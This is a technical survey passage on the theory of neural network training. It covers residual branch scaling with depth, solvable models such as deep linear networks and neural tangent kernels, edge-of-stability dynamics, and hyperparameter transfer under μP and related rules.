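Several theories recommend multiplying each branch by $1/\sqrt{L}$ in a network with $L$ blocks. The reasons vary, and include keeping gradients stable, keeping tokens distinct, and allowing settings to carry over from shallow networks to deep ones. Everett adds that this scaling makes the initial rank independent of depth. Yet the published designs of Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 2, Qwen3, gpt-oss and Kimi K2 all omit this factor.

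Normalization removes part of the conflict. Without it, unscaled branches lead to a mean square of 3 × 10¹⁴ after 48 blocks, so some scaling is unavoidable. With Pre-Norm, the mean square is 49 for unscaled branches and 2 for scaled ones, and both are easy to handle. Pre-Norm also weakens the later branches by itself, which keeps the rank from collapsing. Builders who use it therefore have little reason to scale the branches further to control the signal's size or rank, though they might still do so to carry settings over to deeper networks.

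Everett suspects that stronger branches improve the finished model by pushing layers to build on each other. The evidence is indirect. Unscaled branches are the default, so their use in six models does not show that six teams compared the alternatives. Yizhou Liu and colleagues found in 2026 that the loss of language models improves with depth at about the rate expected of an ensemble, which suggests that the layers of unscaled models do not build on each other much either. But deeper transformers do beat wider ones of equal size on artificial tasks that need several steps of reasoning, so the best ratio may depend on the task.

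Everett found partial alignment in trained GPT-2 models, which also complicates the recommendation because $1/\sqrt{L}$ is the right factor only for unrelated branches. Kim and colleagues enforce this assumption by removing from each branch the component that points along the signal. Their architecture also starts the branches at about $1/\sqrt{L}$. Adding the same removal step to another normalized transformer, nGPT, lowered its loss by 0.275 at 48 layers.

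Showing that a scaling rule is necessary is harder than showing that it works. An earlier version of Emadi's paper contained a theorem on how weights must scale with depth. Emadi removed the depth-scaling claims after a reader, Halil Talha Ertan, found a counterexample to the part that claimed necessity and reviewers found an error in the derivation. In the current version, the bound on attention's sensitivity to its input includes one term that depends on four weight matrices and another that depends on only two, and Emadi notes that the four-matrix term alone cannot give a rule for every network. The $1/\sqrt{L}$ rule is not a general requirement either, because some large Pre-Norm models train with unscaled branches.

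## Simplified networks whose training can be solved exactly

To describe a network once training begins, theorists have to solve the equations of training, which nobody can do for a realistic network. They therefore simplify the network until they can solve the equations, then check how much of the answer holds for realistic networks.

### Networks without activation functions

A *deep linear network* is a stack of weight matrices with no activation functions. A single matrix can represent any function that such a network computes, so any effect of depth must come from training.

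The smallest example has two weights, $a$ and $b$. It turns an input $x$ into $abx$, the correct answer is $sx$, and the loss is $\tfrac12(s-ab)^2$. When the steps are very small, gradient descent becomes a smooth motion called *gradient flow*:

$$\frac{da}{dt}=b\,(s-ab),\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=a\,(s-ab)$$

Time $t$ is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Suppose the weights start equal, which keeps them equal, and write $u=ab$ for what the network has learned so far. The product rule gives

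$$\frac{du}{dt}=(a^2+b^2)(s-u)=2u\,(s-u)$$

The speed of learning is proportional to $u$ itself. A network that starts near zero therefore learns almost nothing for a while, then improves quickly, then levels off at $s$. Solving the equation gives the time at which it is halfway there:

$$t_{1/2}=\frac{1}{2s}\ln\frac{s-u_0}{u_0}$$

If both components start at $u_0=0.001$, the one of strength 3 is half learned at time $\ln(2999)/6\approx1.3$, and the one of strength 1 at $\ln(999)/2\approx3.5$. When the strong component is half learned, the weak one has only reached 0.014.

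Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, showed that the same equation describes whole weight matrices. The singular value decomposition splits the correlation between inputs and correct outputs into components of different strengths. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the starting weights line up with the components, each component follows the equation independently of the others.

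The same calculation works for one weight or for three, and for other starting values:

| Weights in a row | Starting product | Strength 3 half learned at | Strength 1 half learned at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 0.000001 | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 3.1 | 9.1 |

With a single weight, both components are half learned at the same moment, so the order in which they are learned comes from depth. A smaller start or a third layer widens the gap between their learning times. Stopping the training of a small-start network partway leaves it with the strong components and almost none of the weak ones, which is useful if the weak ones are mostly noise. Theorists have proposed this as a reason why learning strong components first helps networks on new data. A smaller start also makes training take longer, and a network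 with two or more layers that starts at exactly zero never begins to learn because $du/dt=0$.

Saxe and colleagues compared their formula with simulations on 32 input patterns, whose correct outputs came from a branching tree of categories. Linear networks that started from small random weights, without the special alignment, followed the predicted curves closely. A network with tanh activations followed them roughly, although Saxe and colleagues warn that this probably depends on the task. They also found that even in very deep linear networks, learning time hardly depends on depth if the starting matrices act like rotations, as in Ji and colleagues' transformers. Ordinary random matrices lack this property.

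### Freezing the features

A different simplification keeps the activation functions and assumes that the weights barely move. The output then changes in proportion to the change in the weights:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta)=f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

For a squared-error loss, gradient flow changes the output on any input $x$ at the rate

$$\frac{df(x)}{dt}=\sum_i K(x,x_i)\,\big(y_i-f(x_i)\big),\qquad K(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0)$$

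where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the training inputs and their correct outputs. $K$ is the *neural tangent kernel*. It measures how much an update on one example moves the output on another. In 2018 Arthur Jacot and colleagues proved that under a standard initialization the kernel stays fixed throughout training as the layers become infinitely wide. Training is then a form of linear regression, which theorists can solve completely.

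The kernel depends on the architecture, so theorists can calculate which functions each architecture learns easily. Simon and colleagues list several successes of this theory. Given the structure of the input data, it accurately predicts a linearized network's average test error on any target function. It also reproduces *double descent*, in which test error rises and then falls again as a model grows. There is some evidence that fine-tuning a language model, which changes the weights only slightly, comes close to this linearized regime.

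The approximation leaves out changes in the kernel during training, which matter even in the two-weight network. That network's kernel is $(a^2+b^2)\,xx'$, the source of the factor $2u$ in the learning equation. Linearizing the network freezes that factor at its starting value, 0.002 in the example above. Both components would then be half learned at the same time, about $t=347$, instead of at 1.3 and 3.5. In the real network, the kernel grows 3,000-fold while the network learns the component of strength 3. This is a very simple case of *feature learning*, in which training changes the internal signals that the output is built from. According to Simon and colleagues, linearized networks often need far more examples than real ones because they cannot learn features.

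### Lazy and rich training

Whether the kernel stays fixed depends on how much the weights have to change. Suppose both weights in the two-weight network start at 1, the target is 1, and we subtract the starting output and multiply the result by $\alpha$. With $\alpha=100$, the product $ab$ only has to reach 1.01, so each weight changes by half a percent and the kernel by one percent. With $\alpha=0.01$, the product has to reach 101, so each weight grows about tenfold and the kernel about a hundredfold.

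*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) named the first kind of training *lazy*. Researchers now call the second kind *rich*. The paper proves that narrower networks can train lazily too. Almost any model whose output starts at zero does so if that output is multiplied by a large enough number. For networks with ReLU activations and no bias terms, larger starting weights have the same effect, as long as the initial output stays small.

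They demonstrated this with a "teacher" network of three hidden neurons, which supplied the correct answers, and a larger "student" network trained to imitate it. In the version they plotted, the inputs had two dimensions, and the student had 20 neurons and trained on 15 examples. When the student started with small weights, its neurons grew and turned until they pointed in the teacher's three directions, but when it started with large weights, they hardly moved. The training loss fell to nearly zero in both cases, so the loss alone would not have revealed the difference.

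The difference appeared on new data. In a test with 100-dimensional inputs, 1,000 examples and 50 student neurons, the loss on new data rose with the size of the starting weights until it leveled off at the linearized network's value. Stopping each run at its best point did not remove the gap, so overlong training could not be the only reason that students with large starting weights did worse.

Chizat and colleagues then forced two standard image networks into the lazy regime on CIFAR-10:

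| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-11, ordinary | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11, linearized | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet, ordinary | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet, linearized | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Fixed random features, no network training | not given | 84.2% |

The gap of about 30 points overstates the value of feature learning. The linearized networks could not fit their training data, which Chizat and colleagues attributed to ill-conditioned equations. Another group's specially designed linearized network had reached 77.4%. That is still well below 90%, and some methods with fixed features easily beat the linearized networks. Lazy training therefore can't be the reason these architectures work so well.

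The initial weight size thus helps determine whether the network learns features at all, besides keeping signals from vanishing or exploding. Width matters too. A two-layer network with $m$ hidden neurons becomes lazy as $m$ grows if its output is divided by $\sqrt m$, but stays rich if the output is divided by $m$. The rules for carrying settings from narrow networks to wide ones build on the second choice. *Three Mechanisms of Feature Learning in a Linear Network* gives an exact solution for a simple two-layer network of any width, with one-dimensional data. The solution covers both regimes and shows how width, the learning rate of each layer, and the scales of the output and the starting weights together determine which one occurs. An ablation that changes one of these settings can therefore accidentally move a network from one regime to the other.

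### The learning rate and the limit of stability

Gradient flow takes infinitely small steps, so it leaves out the learning rate. The simplest problem that brings it back is a parabola, $L(z)=\tfrac12\lambda z^2$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature. One step of gradient descent gives

$$z_{t+1}=z_t-\eta\lambda z_t=(1-\eta\lambda)\,z_t$$

The steps shrink toward the minimum only if $1-\eta\lambda$ lies between −1 and 1, which requires

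$$\lambda<\frac{2}{\eta}$$

For $\eta=0.01$ the limit is 200. With a curvature of 190, each step multiplies $z$ by −0.9, so $z$ alternates in sign and shrinks toward zero. With a curvature of 210, the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps $z$ is 117 times as large as at the start.

A network's loss curves by different amounts in different directions. The *sharpness* is the largest of these curvatures, the top eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives). In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained networks on the full dataset at every step and found that the sharpness rose until it reached $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and then hovered there for the rest of training. The loss went up and down from step to step but still fell in the long run, even though one would expect training to work only if the sharpness stayed below $2/\eta$. They called this regime the *edge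 of stability*.

*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical example, a vision transformer trained at $\eta=0.01$. Its sharpness reached 200 at about step 2,900. The weights then began to move back and forth along the sharpest direction in growing swings, as the parabola predicts, and the loss started to rise. Then the sharpness dropped below 200 and the swings shrank.

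### Why training does not blow up

The two-weight network contains an exact version of this rescue. Under gradient flow, $a^2-b^2$ never changes. Under gradient descent with real steps, a little algebra gives

$$a_{t+1}^2-b_{t+1}^2=(1-\eta^2r_t^2)\,(a_t^2-b_t^2)$$

where $r_t=s-a_tb_t$ is the current error. Every step with a nonzero error therefore shrinks the imbalance between the weights, as long as $\eta|r_t|$ is below 1. At a minimum the sharpness is $a^2+b^2$, which is lowest when the weights are balanced. Large swings mean large errors, so they push the network toward flatter minima.

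Alex Damian and colleagues found the general mechanism, which they called *self-stabilization*. Let $\bar w$ be the center of the swings, $v$ the sharpest direction, and $z$ the current displacement along it. Expanding the gradient around the center gives

$$\nabla L(\bar w+zv)\approx\nabla L(\bar w)+z\lambda v+\tfrac12z^2\,\nabla\lambda(\bar w)$$

The second term causes the oscillation. Standard analyses stop at this term and predict that training will diverge. The third term is the gradient of the sharpness, so each step down the loss also slightly lowers the sharpness. This term grows with $z^2$, so its effect is small at first and then increases suddenly.

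The individual swings are hard to predict, especially when several directions reach the limit together. Cohen and colleagues avoid this by averaging over them. The second term then cancels, because $z$ is positive as often as negative, but $z^2$ does not:

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\eta\Big[\nabla L(w)+\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\nabla\lambda(w)\Big]$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the average of $z^2$. They do not fit it to the data. At the edge the sharpness stays constant, and only one value of $\sigma^2$ makes that happen:

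$$\sigma^2=\frac{2\,\langle\nabla\lambda,-\nabla L\rangle}{\|\nabla\lambda\|^2}$$

The resulting smooth path, called a *central flow*, follows the gradient of the loss minus any part that would raise the sharpness past the limit.

Cohen and colleagues tested the central flow on six architectures, including a convolutional network, a transformer and a newer sequence model called Mamba, using CIFAR-10 images and a sorting task. The central flow generally stayed close to the real weights throughout training, while gradient flow drifted away once training reached the edge of stability. The central flow also matched the smoothed loss curve and the size of the swings. The match with the swings is the most convincing, because they derived $\sigma^2$ from the sharpness alone, without using the measured swings.

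The fit is worse at high learning rates, with cross-entropy (the loss that language models use), and in networks with ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero. The original derivation of the central flow is also informal, though *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) has since derived it more carefully, assuming that the loss forms a sharp valley. The central flow holds the sharpness at exactly $2/\eta$, while the model in *Edge Flow* (2026) also reproduces how the sharpness overshoots and settles. *Rod Flow* (2026) gives a third model, which follows the swings on a finer time scale, and *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) extends that model to momentum and Adam.

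All of these accounts imply that the learning rate affects which solution training reaches, as well as how fast. Halving it doubles the maximum sharpness at which training is stable, so the network follows a different path and ends up making different predictions. In the two-weight network with $s=1$, the weights (4, 0.25) and (1, 1) are both perfect solutions, with sharpness of about 16 and 2. At a learning rate of 0.2, the maximum is 10, so gradient descent can settle at (1, 1) but not at (4, 0.25).

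### Whether flatter is better

Since the 1990s, researchers have suspected that networks in flat minima do better on new data. If so, a high learning rate would improve the finished network as well as save time. Sharpness-aware minimization, an optimizer designed to find flat regions, often improves test accuracy, which gives the suspicion some support.

A sharper solution doesn't necessarily do worse on new data, though. In the two-weight example, (4, 0.25) is eight times as sharp as (1, 1), but the two solutions give the same output for every input, so they must do equally well on new data. Sharpness depends partly on how scale is distributed among the weights, which can change without affecting test error. Laurent Dinh and colleagues made the same argument for ReLU networks in 2017.

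Galli, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Flatland*, found networks that failed because they became too flat. They were looking for the largest steps at which gradient descent still converges. At each update, their method doubles the step size as long as the new loss stays below a reference level, which can be higher than the current loss, and otherwise halves it. This put training at the edge of stability from the start, and in many runs the sharpness fell to a surprisingly exact value, $2/C$, where $C$ is the number of classes.

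They proved that it can't go lower. With the squared-error loss

$$L=\frac1C\sum_{k=1}^{C}(f_k-y_k)^2$$

averaged over the examples, the last layer normally adds a constant, or bias, to each output $f_k$. The second derivative with respect to each of these constants is $2/C$ whatever the rest of the network does, and the top eigenvalue of a Hessian is at least as large as any entry on its diagonal. With ten classes, the floor is 0.2.

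Networks that reached the floor within about 100 steps got stuck there, with accuracy no better than guessing. In at least one layer, over 95% of the neurons output roughly zero, and hardly any gradient reached the hidden layers. The points where they got stuck were saddle points, not minima. The loss was probably flat because most of the weights had stopped affecting the output.

The stability limit for a step of size $C$ is a sharpness of exactly $2/C$, so Galli and colleagues kept every step below $C$ to let the network stay in slightly sharper regions. Runs that had failed then reached low training loss and better test accuracy. Galli and colleagues used only 5,000 training images per dataset and say that the accuracy comparisons need larger experiments. But the failure also appeared with small batches, vision transformers and cross-entropy loss.

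The successful networks were still very flat, just above the floor. MCML's *When Flatter Is Not Always Better* (2026), a summary from the research center where several team members work, cautions against concluding that flatness is unimportant. The experiment does rule out using flatness as a goal by itself, or judging a learning rate by the flatness it produces.

### What the models leave out

Each model is solvable because it omits something that matters in practice. Deep linear networks have no activation functions, and linearized networks have no feature learning. Central flows keep the real network but take its loss surface as given, so they can't explain how a skip connection or a normalization layer changes that surface. They also assume that every step uses the full dataset, whereas large models train on small random batches. These batches push training toward low curvature even more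 strongly, and nobody knows whether a single smooth path can describe the average of such a run.

Newer models keep both the activation functions and the feature learning but simplify the data. In one family, the inputs are random and the correct answer depends on only one or a few directions in them. Theorists have proved that a network which learns those directions needs fewer examples than any kernel method, which explains Chizat and colleagues' student–teacher result in a setting simple enough to analyze mathematically. ICLR Blogposts' *A primer on analytical learning dynamics of nonlinear neural networks* sets out the usual conditions for solving student–teacher networks, which are inputs that follow a bell curve and far more input dimensions than hidden neurons. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) instead builds a theory of ReLU networks out of linear ones, which is possible because a ReLU network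 acts as a linear network while the same neurons stay switched on.

Theorists have also solved small models of attention, memorization and modular arithmetic. They don't yet have a common framework for these solutions, which they would need to study how ingredients interact.

### How well the models predict

The prediction test requires a theory to give a number before the network is trained. The formula for deep linear networks does this with no adjustable constant, and it is accurate for linear networks. It was only approximately right for the tanh network, and for a language model it can at most suggest the order in which things are learned. Kernel theory accurately predicts the test error of lazy networks, but most networks people use are not lazy.

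The stability limit does much better, because anyone who knows the learning rate can calculate $2/\eta$ in advance, and in full-batch training the sharpness of very different architectures rises to about that value. Cohen and colleagues found this by experiment before it was explained, but the theory has no adjustable constants that could have been chosen to fit the result, just as Einstein's had none when it explained Mercury's orbit.

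Central flows predict more, but in a weaker sense, because computing one requires the gradient, the sharpness and the gradient of the sharpness at every point along the way. This is practical only for small networks. The predictions test the explanation, which mostly holds up, but they don't remove the need to train the network. Central flows also assume that sharpness rises. Theorists have proved that it does in some deep linear networks but can't yet explain why it does in realistic ones, so they can't calculate from the training setup when a new network will reach the edge of stability.

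## Predicting the settings of large networks from small ones

Before an expensive training run, builders mostly need a few good settings, above all the learning rate, rather than a prediction of the run's whole course. They can find the best settings for a small network by trying many, so they need a theory of how those settings change with network size.

The best-known theory of this kind is μP, the Maximal Update Parameterization, which Greg Yang and Edward Hu proposed in 2021. A *parameterization* is a set of rules for how the starting weights, learning rates and fixed multipliers depend on the network's size.

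### Why wide networks need smaller steps

Take a hidden weight matrix $W$ in a network of width $n$, trained with Adam. It turns an input vector $x$ into outputs $y_i=\sum_jW_{ij}x_j$. For one example, the gradient of $W_{ij}$ is $\delta_ix_j$, where $\delta_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $y_i$. Adam divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so every entry moves by about the learning rate $\eta$, and only the sign of the gradient matters:

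$$\Delta W_{ij}\approx-\eta\,\text{sign}(\delta_i)\,\text{sign}(x_j)$$

If the same input comes through again, each output has shifted by

$$\Delta y_i=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Delta W_{ij}\,x_j\approx-\eta\,\text{sign}(\delta_i)\sum_{j=1}^{n}|x_j|$$

All $n$ terms have the same sign, so the shift is about $\eta n$ times the average size of an input number. Suppose that average is 0.8 and $\eta=0.003$. At width 256, each output shifts by about 0.6. That is large but tolerable if outputs are typically around 1. At width 8,192, each output shifts by about 20. To bring the shift back to 0.6, the learning rate has to fall 32-fold, to about 0.00009. In general, the rate must fall as $1/n$.

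The starting weights are independent of the input, so their terms mostly cancel, as in the earlier signal calculation, and their sum grows only as $\sqrt n$. The update's sum grows faster because its entries line up with the input that produced them, an effect theorists call *alignment*. Without alignment, going from width 256 to 8,192 would require only a 5.7-fold cut in the learning rate.

Other layers need other rules. These are the ones for Adam, with the usual practice for comparison:

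| | Input weights | Hidden weights | Output weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variance of starting weights, usual | constant | $1/n$ | $1/n$ |
| Variance of starting weights, μP | constant | $1/n$ | $1/n^2$ |
| Learning rate, usual | constant | constant | constant |
| Learning rate, μP | constant | $1/n$ | $1/n$ |

The input layer, which in a language model is the table of token vectors, keeps its learning rate because the number of inputs doesn't grow with the network's width. The output layer sums over $n$ numbers, so its rate falls like that of a hidden matrix. Its starting weights must also be smaller than usual, because the gradient reaches earlier layers through them. Training may therefore move the features in the direction of those weights, and the $n$ small changes then add up in the output. For transformers, μP also divides attention scores by the number of entries in the key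 vector instead of the square root of that number, since queries and keys become correlated during training.

Lowering one learning rate for the whole network can't achieve the same result, because a rate low enough for the hidden matrices of a very wide network would leave its token vectors almost unchanged.

Yang and Hu derived these rules by studying what happens as the width goes to infinity. As Simon and colleagues summarize the result, every scaling that neither explodes nor leaves the network unchanged leads to either lazy or rich training, and μP gives the rich kind. If training has a well-defined limit, the curve of final loss against learning rate should settle into a fixed shape as the network widens, with its lowest point at a fixed learning rate. A builder could then find that learning rate on a narrow network.

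### The tests of 2022

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, extended μP to Adam and tested whether settings carry over. They first widened a small image network from 256 to 8,192 neurons per layer. Under the usual rules, the best learning rate changed by about a factor of ten. Under μP, the best rate at width 128 was also best at 8,192.

They then tuned small models and copied the settings to larger ones:

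| Large model | Small model | Score with copied settings | Score to beat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translation, 40 million weights | 4 million | BLEU 35.33 | 35.00 |
| BERT-large, 350 million | 13 million | loss 1.683 | 1.731 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 40 million | loss 1.98 | 2.03 |

In the translation test, the baseline was the large model tuned directly with the same amount of compute, which was enough for 64 trials on the small model but only 5 on the large one. In the other two tests, the baselines used settings that other groups had published. Trying 256 combinations for BERT used about as much compute as training BERT-large once, and the GPT-3 search used 7% as much as the final run. When the researchers copied settings without μP in the translation and BERT tests, training diverged.

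The GPT-3 comparison is the weakest of the three. The researchers discovered afterward that their baseline used a different kind of attention from the μP model. They had also trained the μP model in higher numerical precision to stop it from diverging. They excluded dropout and weight decay from the method because the regularization a network needs depends on the amount of data as well as on width.

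### Adding depth

The width rules assume a fixed number of layers. For deeper networks, theorists multiply each branch by a power of the number of blocks $L$:

$$x_{\ell+1}=x_\ell+L^{-\alpha}f_\ell(x_\ell)$$

According to the earlier signal calculation, an exponent of 1/2 suits an untrained network, and an exponent of 1 shrinks its branches too much. But during training, updates to different blocks can push the signal in the same direction, so that $L$ contributions of size $1/L$ add up to a substantial change.

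Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, argue for an exponent of 1, which they call CompleteP. Their argument starts from a branch with just two weights, $w_2w_1h$, where $h$ is the incoming signal. Changing both weights changes the branch's contribution by

$$L^{-\alpha}\,(w_2\,\Delta w_1+w_1\,\Delta w_2+\Delta w_1\Delta w_2)\,h$$

The blocks' total contribution neither vanishes nor explodes only if each $\Delta w$ scales as $L^{\alpha-1}$. The last term, the nonlinear part of the change, is then smaller than the other two by a factor proportional to $L^{\alpha-1}$. If $\alpha = 1/2$, its share shrinks eightfold between 2 and 128 blocks, so each block of a very deep network trains almost lazily. Its share stays the same if $\alpha = 1$. The best settings for a shallow network depend on both the linear and nonlinear parts of the change, which would explain why they suit a deep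 network only if the balance between them is preserved.

In experiments with transformers of 2 to 128 layers, the best learning rate and starting weights stayed stable under CompleteP, but not under the usual practice, plain μP or the 1/2 exponent. Dey and colleagues also trained models with 1.5 billion weights (not counting the token tables) on 20 tokens per weight. Compared with plain μP, CompleteP saved 11.8% of the compute at the best shape, which had 32 layers, and 34.4% in a model with 179 layers. The 1/2 exponent did worse than no depth correction.

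CompleteP's branch multiplier is relative to the small model, which had two layers and unscaled branches. At 128 layers it is therefore 1/64.

An earlier group that included Yang had concluded that 1/2 was the best exponent in practice and that no exponent would allow true transfer across depth. Theory had narrowed the choice to a range from 1/2 to 1, and Dey and colleagues' experiments favored 1. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) supports their choice for newer optimizers. In its experiments, the learning rate transferred across width and depth under CompleteP-style rules with Muon and Shampoo, but failed to transfer across depth under a 1/2-type rule with Muon.

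A learning rate tuned at one depth can fail in a much deeper network. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) tuned a 12-layer μP network on CIFAR and reused the learning rate on ImageNet. The rate worked well for wider networks of the same depth, but a substantially deeper one fitted even its training data poorly. The dataset had also changed, and μP's inventors had not promised that settings would transfer between datasets.

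### Batch size and training length

To study batch size, theorists treat the random errors in the gradient as noise acting on a smooth path. Suppose a builder quadruples the batch size and takes a quarter as many steps, so that the network sees the same data. Under plain gradient descent, quadrupling the learning rate then keeps both the distance covered and the total effect of the noise the same.

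When noise dominates the gradient, Adam needs only twice the learning rate for a batch four times as large. The larger batch halves the typical gradient size. Adam divides by that size, so the useful part of each step doubles, and doubling the learning rate gives the fourfold increase needed. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) builds on this argument to carry settings across batch sizes, along with the other dimensions in its title. The argument holds only while the steps are small enough for the smooth path to approximate training well.

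Training length is harder because the usual derivation of μP keeps the number of steps fixed as the network widens, while builders train wider networks for more steps. Doubling a network's width gives it about four times as many weights, so at a constant number of tokens per weight and a constant batch size, it trains for about four times as many steps. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) found that with μP, the best learning rate at one width also worked at others in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their feed-forward blocks. But longer runs still favored lower rates. The paper adds a cube-root rule for length, so a run eight times as long should use half the peak learning rate.

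### Is alignment the reason it works?

The $1/n$ rule depends on updates staying aligned with their inputs. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (Everett, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) measured this alignment in language models on a scale where 0.5 means none and 1 means full. Alignment started at 0.5 and varied throughout training. It never exceeded 0.8 in the feed-forward layers, and it rose above 0.9 in the output layer under μP, but only early in training.

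They also trained tens of thousands of models, at widths from 128 to 16,384, to compare μP with three other parameterizations, including the standard one. With a suitable learning rate for each kind of layer, the best base rate barely changed with width in three of the four, and the fourth came fairly close. So μP is not the only parameterization that allows transfer. These are the losses of the largest models, with 26.8 billion weights:

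| | One rate for all layers | Rates scaled by layer | Scaled by layer, with tuned constants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 2.625 | 2.576 | 2.572 |
| μP | 2.727 | 2.646 | 2.599 |

The constants are fixed multipliers for each kind of layer, tuned at width 1,024 and reused at every size. Everett and colleagues point out that the 2022 experiments used scaled rates and tuned constants for μP but neither for the standard parameterization. That is like comparing 2.599 with 2.625, which makes μP look better. When both are set up the same way, the standard parameterization performs better. Its model with 15.3 billion weights even outperformed the μP model with 26.8 billion.

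The winning learning rates match those in the μP table above, constant for the token table and falling as $1/n$ for the hidden and output layers. Only the rule for the output layer's starting weights changed. In effect, Everett and colleagues ran an ablation on μP and found that the learning rates mattered but the small starting output weights were dispensable.

The learning rates that worked best also support the $1/n$ exponent more strongly than their alignment measurements do. They tried rates derived by assuming no alignment, which fall as $1/\sqrt n$ in the hidden layers. In the three parameterizations that transferred well, the best base rate still fell roughly as $n^{-0.6}$, which brought the overall rate close to $1/n$. The no-alignment rules did better with a variant of Adam that also multiplies each update by the size of the weights. For Adam itself, assuming full alignment predicts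 the right learning rate, even though alignment is only partial for most of training.

### What weight decay does

Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, offer a way out of that puzzle. They look at the size of an update relative to the weights it changes. AdamW multiplies the weights by $1-\eta\lambda$ at every step, where $\lambda$ is the weight decay coefficient. For a matrix with $N$ entries, this lowers the squared size of the weights by about $2\eta\lambda\|W\|^2$, while the update adds about $\eta^2N$. The two effects balance when

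$$\|W\|^2=\frac{\eta N}{2\lambda},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad\frac{\|\Delta W\|}{\|W\|}=\frac{\eta\sqrt N}{\|W\|}=\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$$

Late in training, then, the relative size of the updates depends only on the product of learning rate and weight decay.

Suppose a builder makes the network 16 times as wide and, following μP, divides the learning rate by 16. If the weight decay coefficient stays the same, relative updates end up four times smaller than in the narrow network, as the theory behind μP requires. If the builder multiplies the coefficient by 16, which researchers call *independent* weight decay, the product of learning rate and coefficient stays the same, and relative updates end up as large as before. Several groups had already found that learning rates transfer better with independent weight decay. Kosson and colleagues confirmed this in language models with up to a billion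 weights and pointed out that the finding contradicts the theory.

Their measurements suggest why the contradiction helps. At the start of training, updates are much better aligned with the inputs than the weights are, and this gap grows with width, as μP assumes. The gap soon disappears at every width, and from then on wide and narrow networks need relative updates of the same size.

The cause seems to be the batch size. Each example's contribution to an update lines up with that example, while the contributions of the other $B-1$ examples are more or less random with respect to it. Each of those is weaker by a factor of about $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the width, but their combined effect grows as $\sqrt B$, so they dominate when the batch is much larger than the width. The batches in these experiments had about a million tokens, and the widest layers had about 6,000 inputs. Theorists had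 derived μP for a width that goes to infinity while the batch size stays fixed. Early in training, the examples' contributions point in similar directions, and the network behaves as if the batch were small.

On this account, μP with independent weight decay acts mainly as a form of warmup, keeping the first updates small before its effect wears off. Kosson and colleagues tested this by dropping μP's scaling and adding an explicit warmup in which the learning rate rises exponentially from a fraction of its normal value. Learning rates then transferred well again, although the method needed tuning and was less stable at high rates. Stretching the ordinary linear warmup to half of training was not enough. So μP's scaling and a suitable warmup are another pair of ingredients that can substitute for each other.

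Everett and colleagues used no weight decay in their main experiments, but their learning rates still transferred from small networks to large ones. Kosson and colleagues explain that without decay the weights keep growing, roughly in proportion to the peak learning rate. The size of the updates relative to the weights then depends little on that rate. The result is similar to that of weight decay, but with less control.

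Nobody has settled how weight decay should change with network size. *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (2025) derived rules under which weight decay and learning rate transferred together between widths 256 and 2,048. But *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) lists three conflicting published rules. One lowers weight decay in proportion to the amount of data, another in proportion to the square root of data times model size, and the third in proportion to width. All three also conflict with observations that larger models benefit from more weight decay.

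Keeping the product $\eta\lambda$ fixed also has a drawback when wider networks train for longer, because the total decay then grows with width. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* found that transfer became less reliable in this setting as weight decay increased. Making the product fall with the square of the width seemed to help, but the paper gives no fundamental reason why total decay should stay constant.

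Short experiments can miss the effects of weight decay. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) found no significant benefit from weight decay in runs of 2,000 steps. One combination Kosson and colleagues used was a learning rate of 0.004 and a decay coefficient of 0.1. With those settings, decay takes about 2,500 steps at the full learning rate to shrink an old weight by a factor of 2.7.

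### Why a narrow network is a good enough guide

Even where the infinite-width limit exists, it may not help at practical widths. *Tensor Programs V* describes this difficulty as a puzzle. The small network must be wide enough that its best learning rate matches the large network's, but its loss must still be clearly worse, or there would be no reason to train the large one. The best learning rate must therefore converge much faster than the loss as width grows, and the infinite-width theory doesn't explain why it would.

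Hayou (2025), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, proved that the best learning rate does settle, for deep linear networks trained by gradient descent. The case of a single training example shows how. Under μP the output starts near zero. One step changes each of $L$ hidden matrices, and each change adds about $\eta ky$ to the output, where $y$ is the correct answer and $k$ is the mean square of the input numbers. Terms with higher powers of $\eta$ vanish as the network widens. The output after one step is therefore about $L\eta ky$, and it equals $y$ when

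$$\eta=\frac{1}{Lk}$$

This formula does not contain the width $n$. At finite width, the gap between the best rate and this value shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$. Hayou also proved convergence for any fixed number of steps, and showed that under the standard parameterization, with no scaling of the rate, the best rate goes to zero. But the formula does contain the depth $L$, so the best rate for these networks, which have no skip connections, does not carry over to a different depth.

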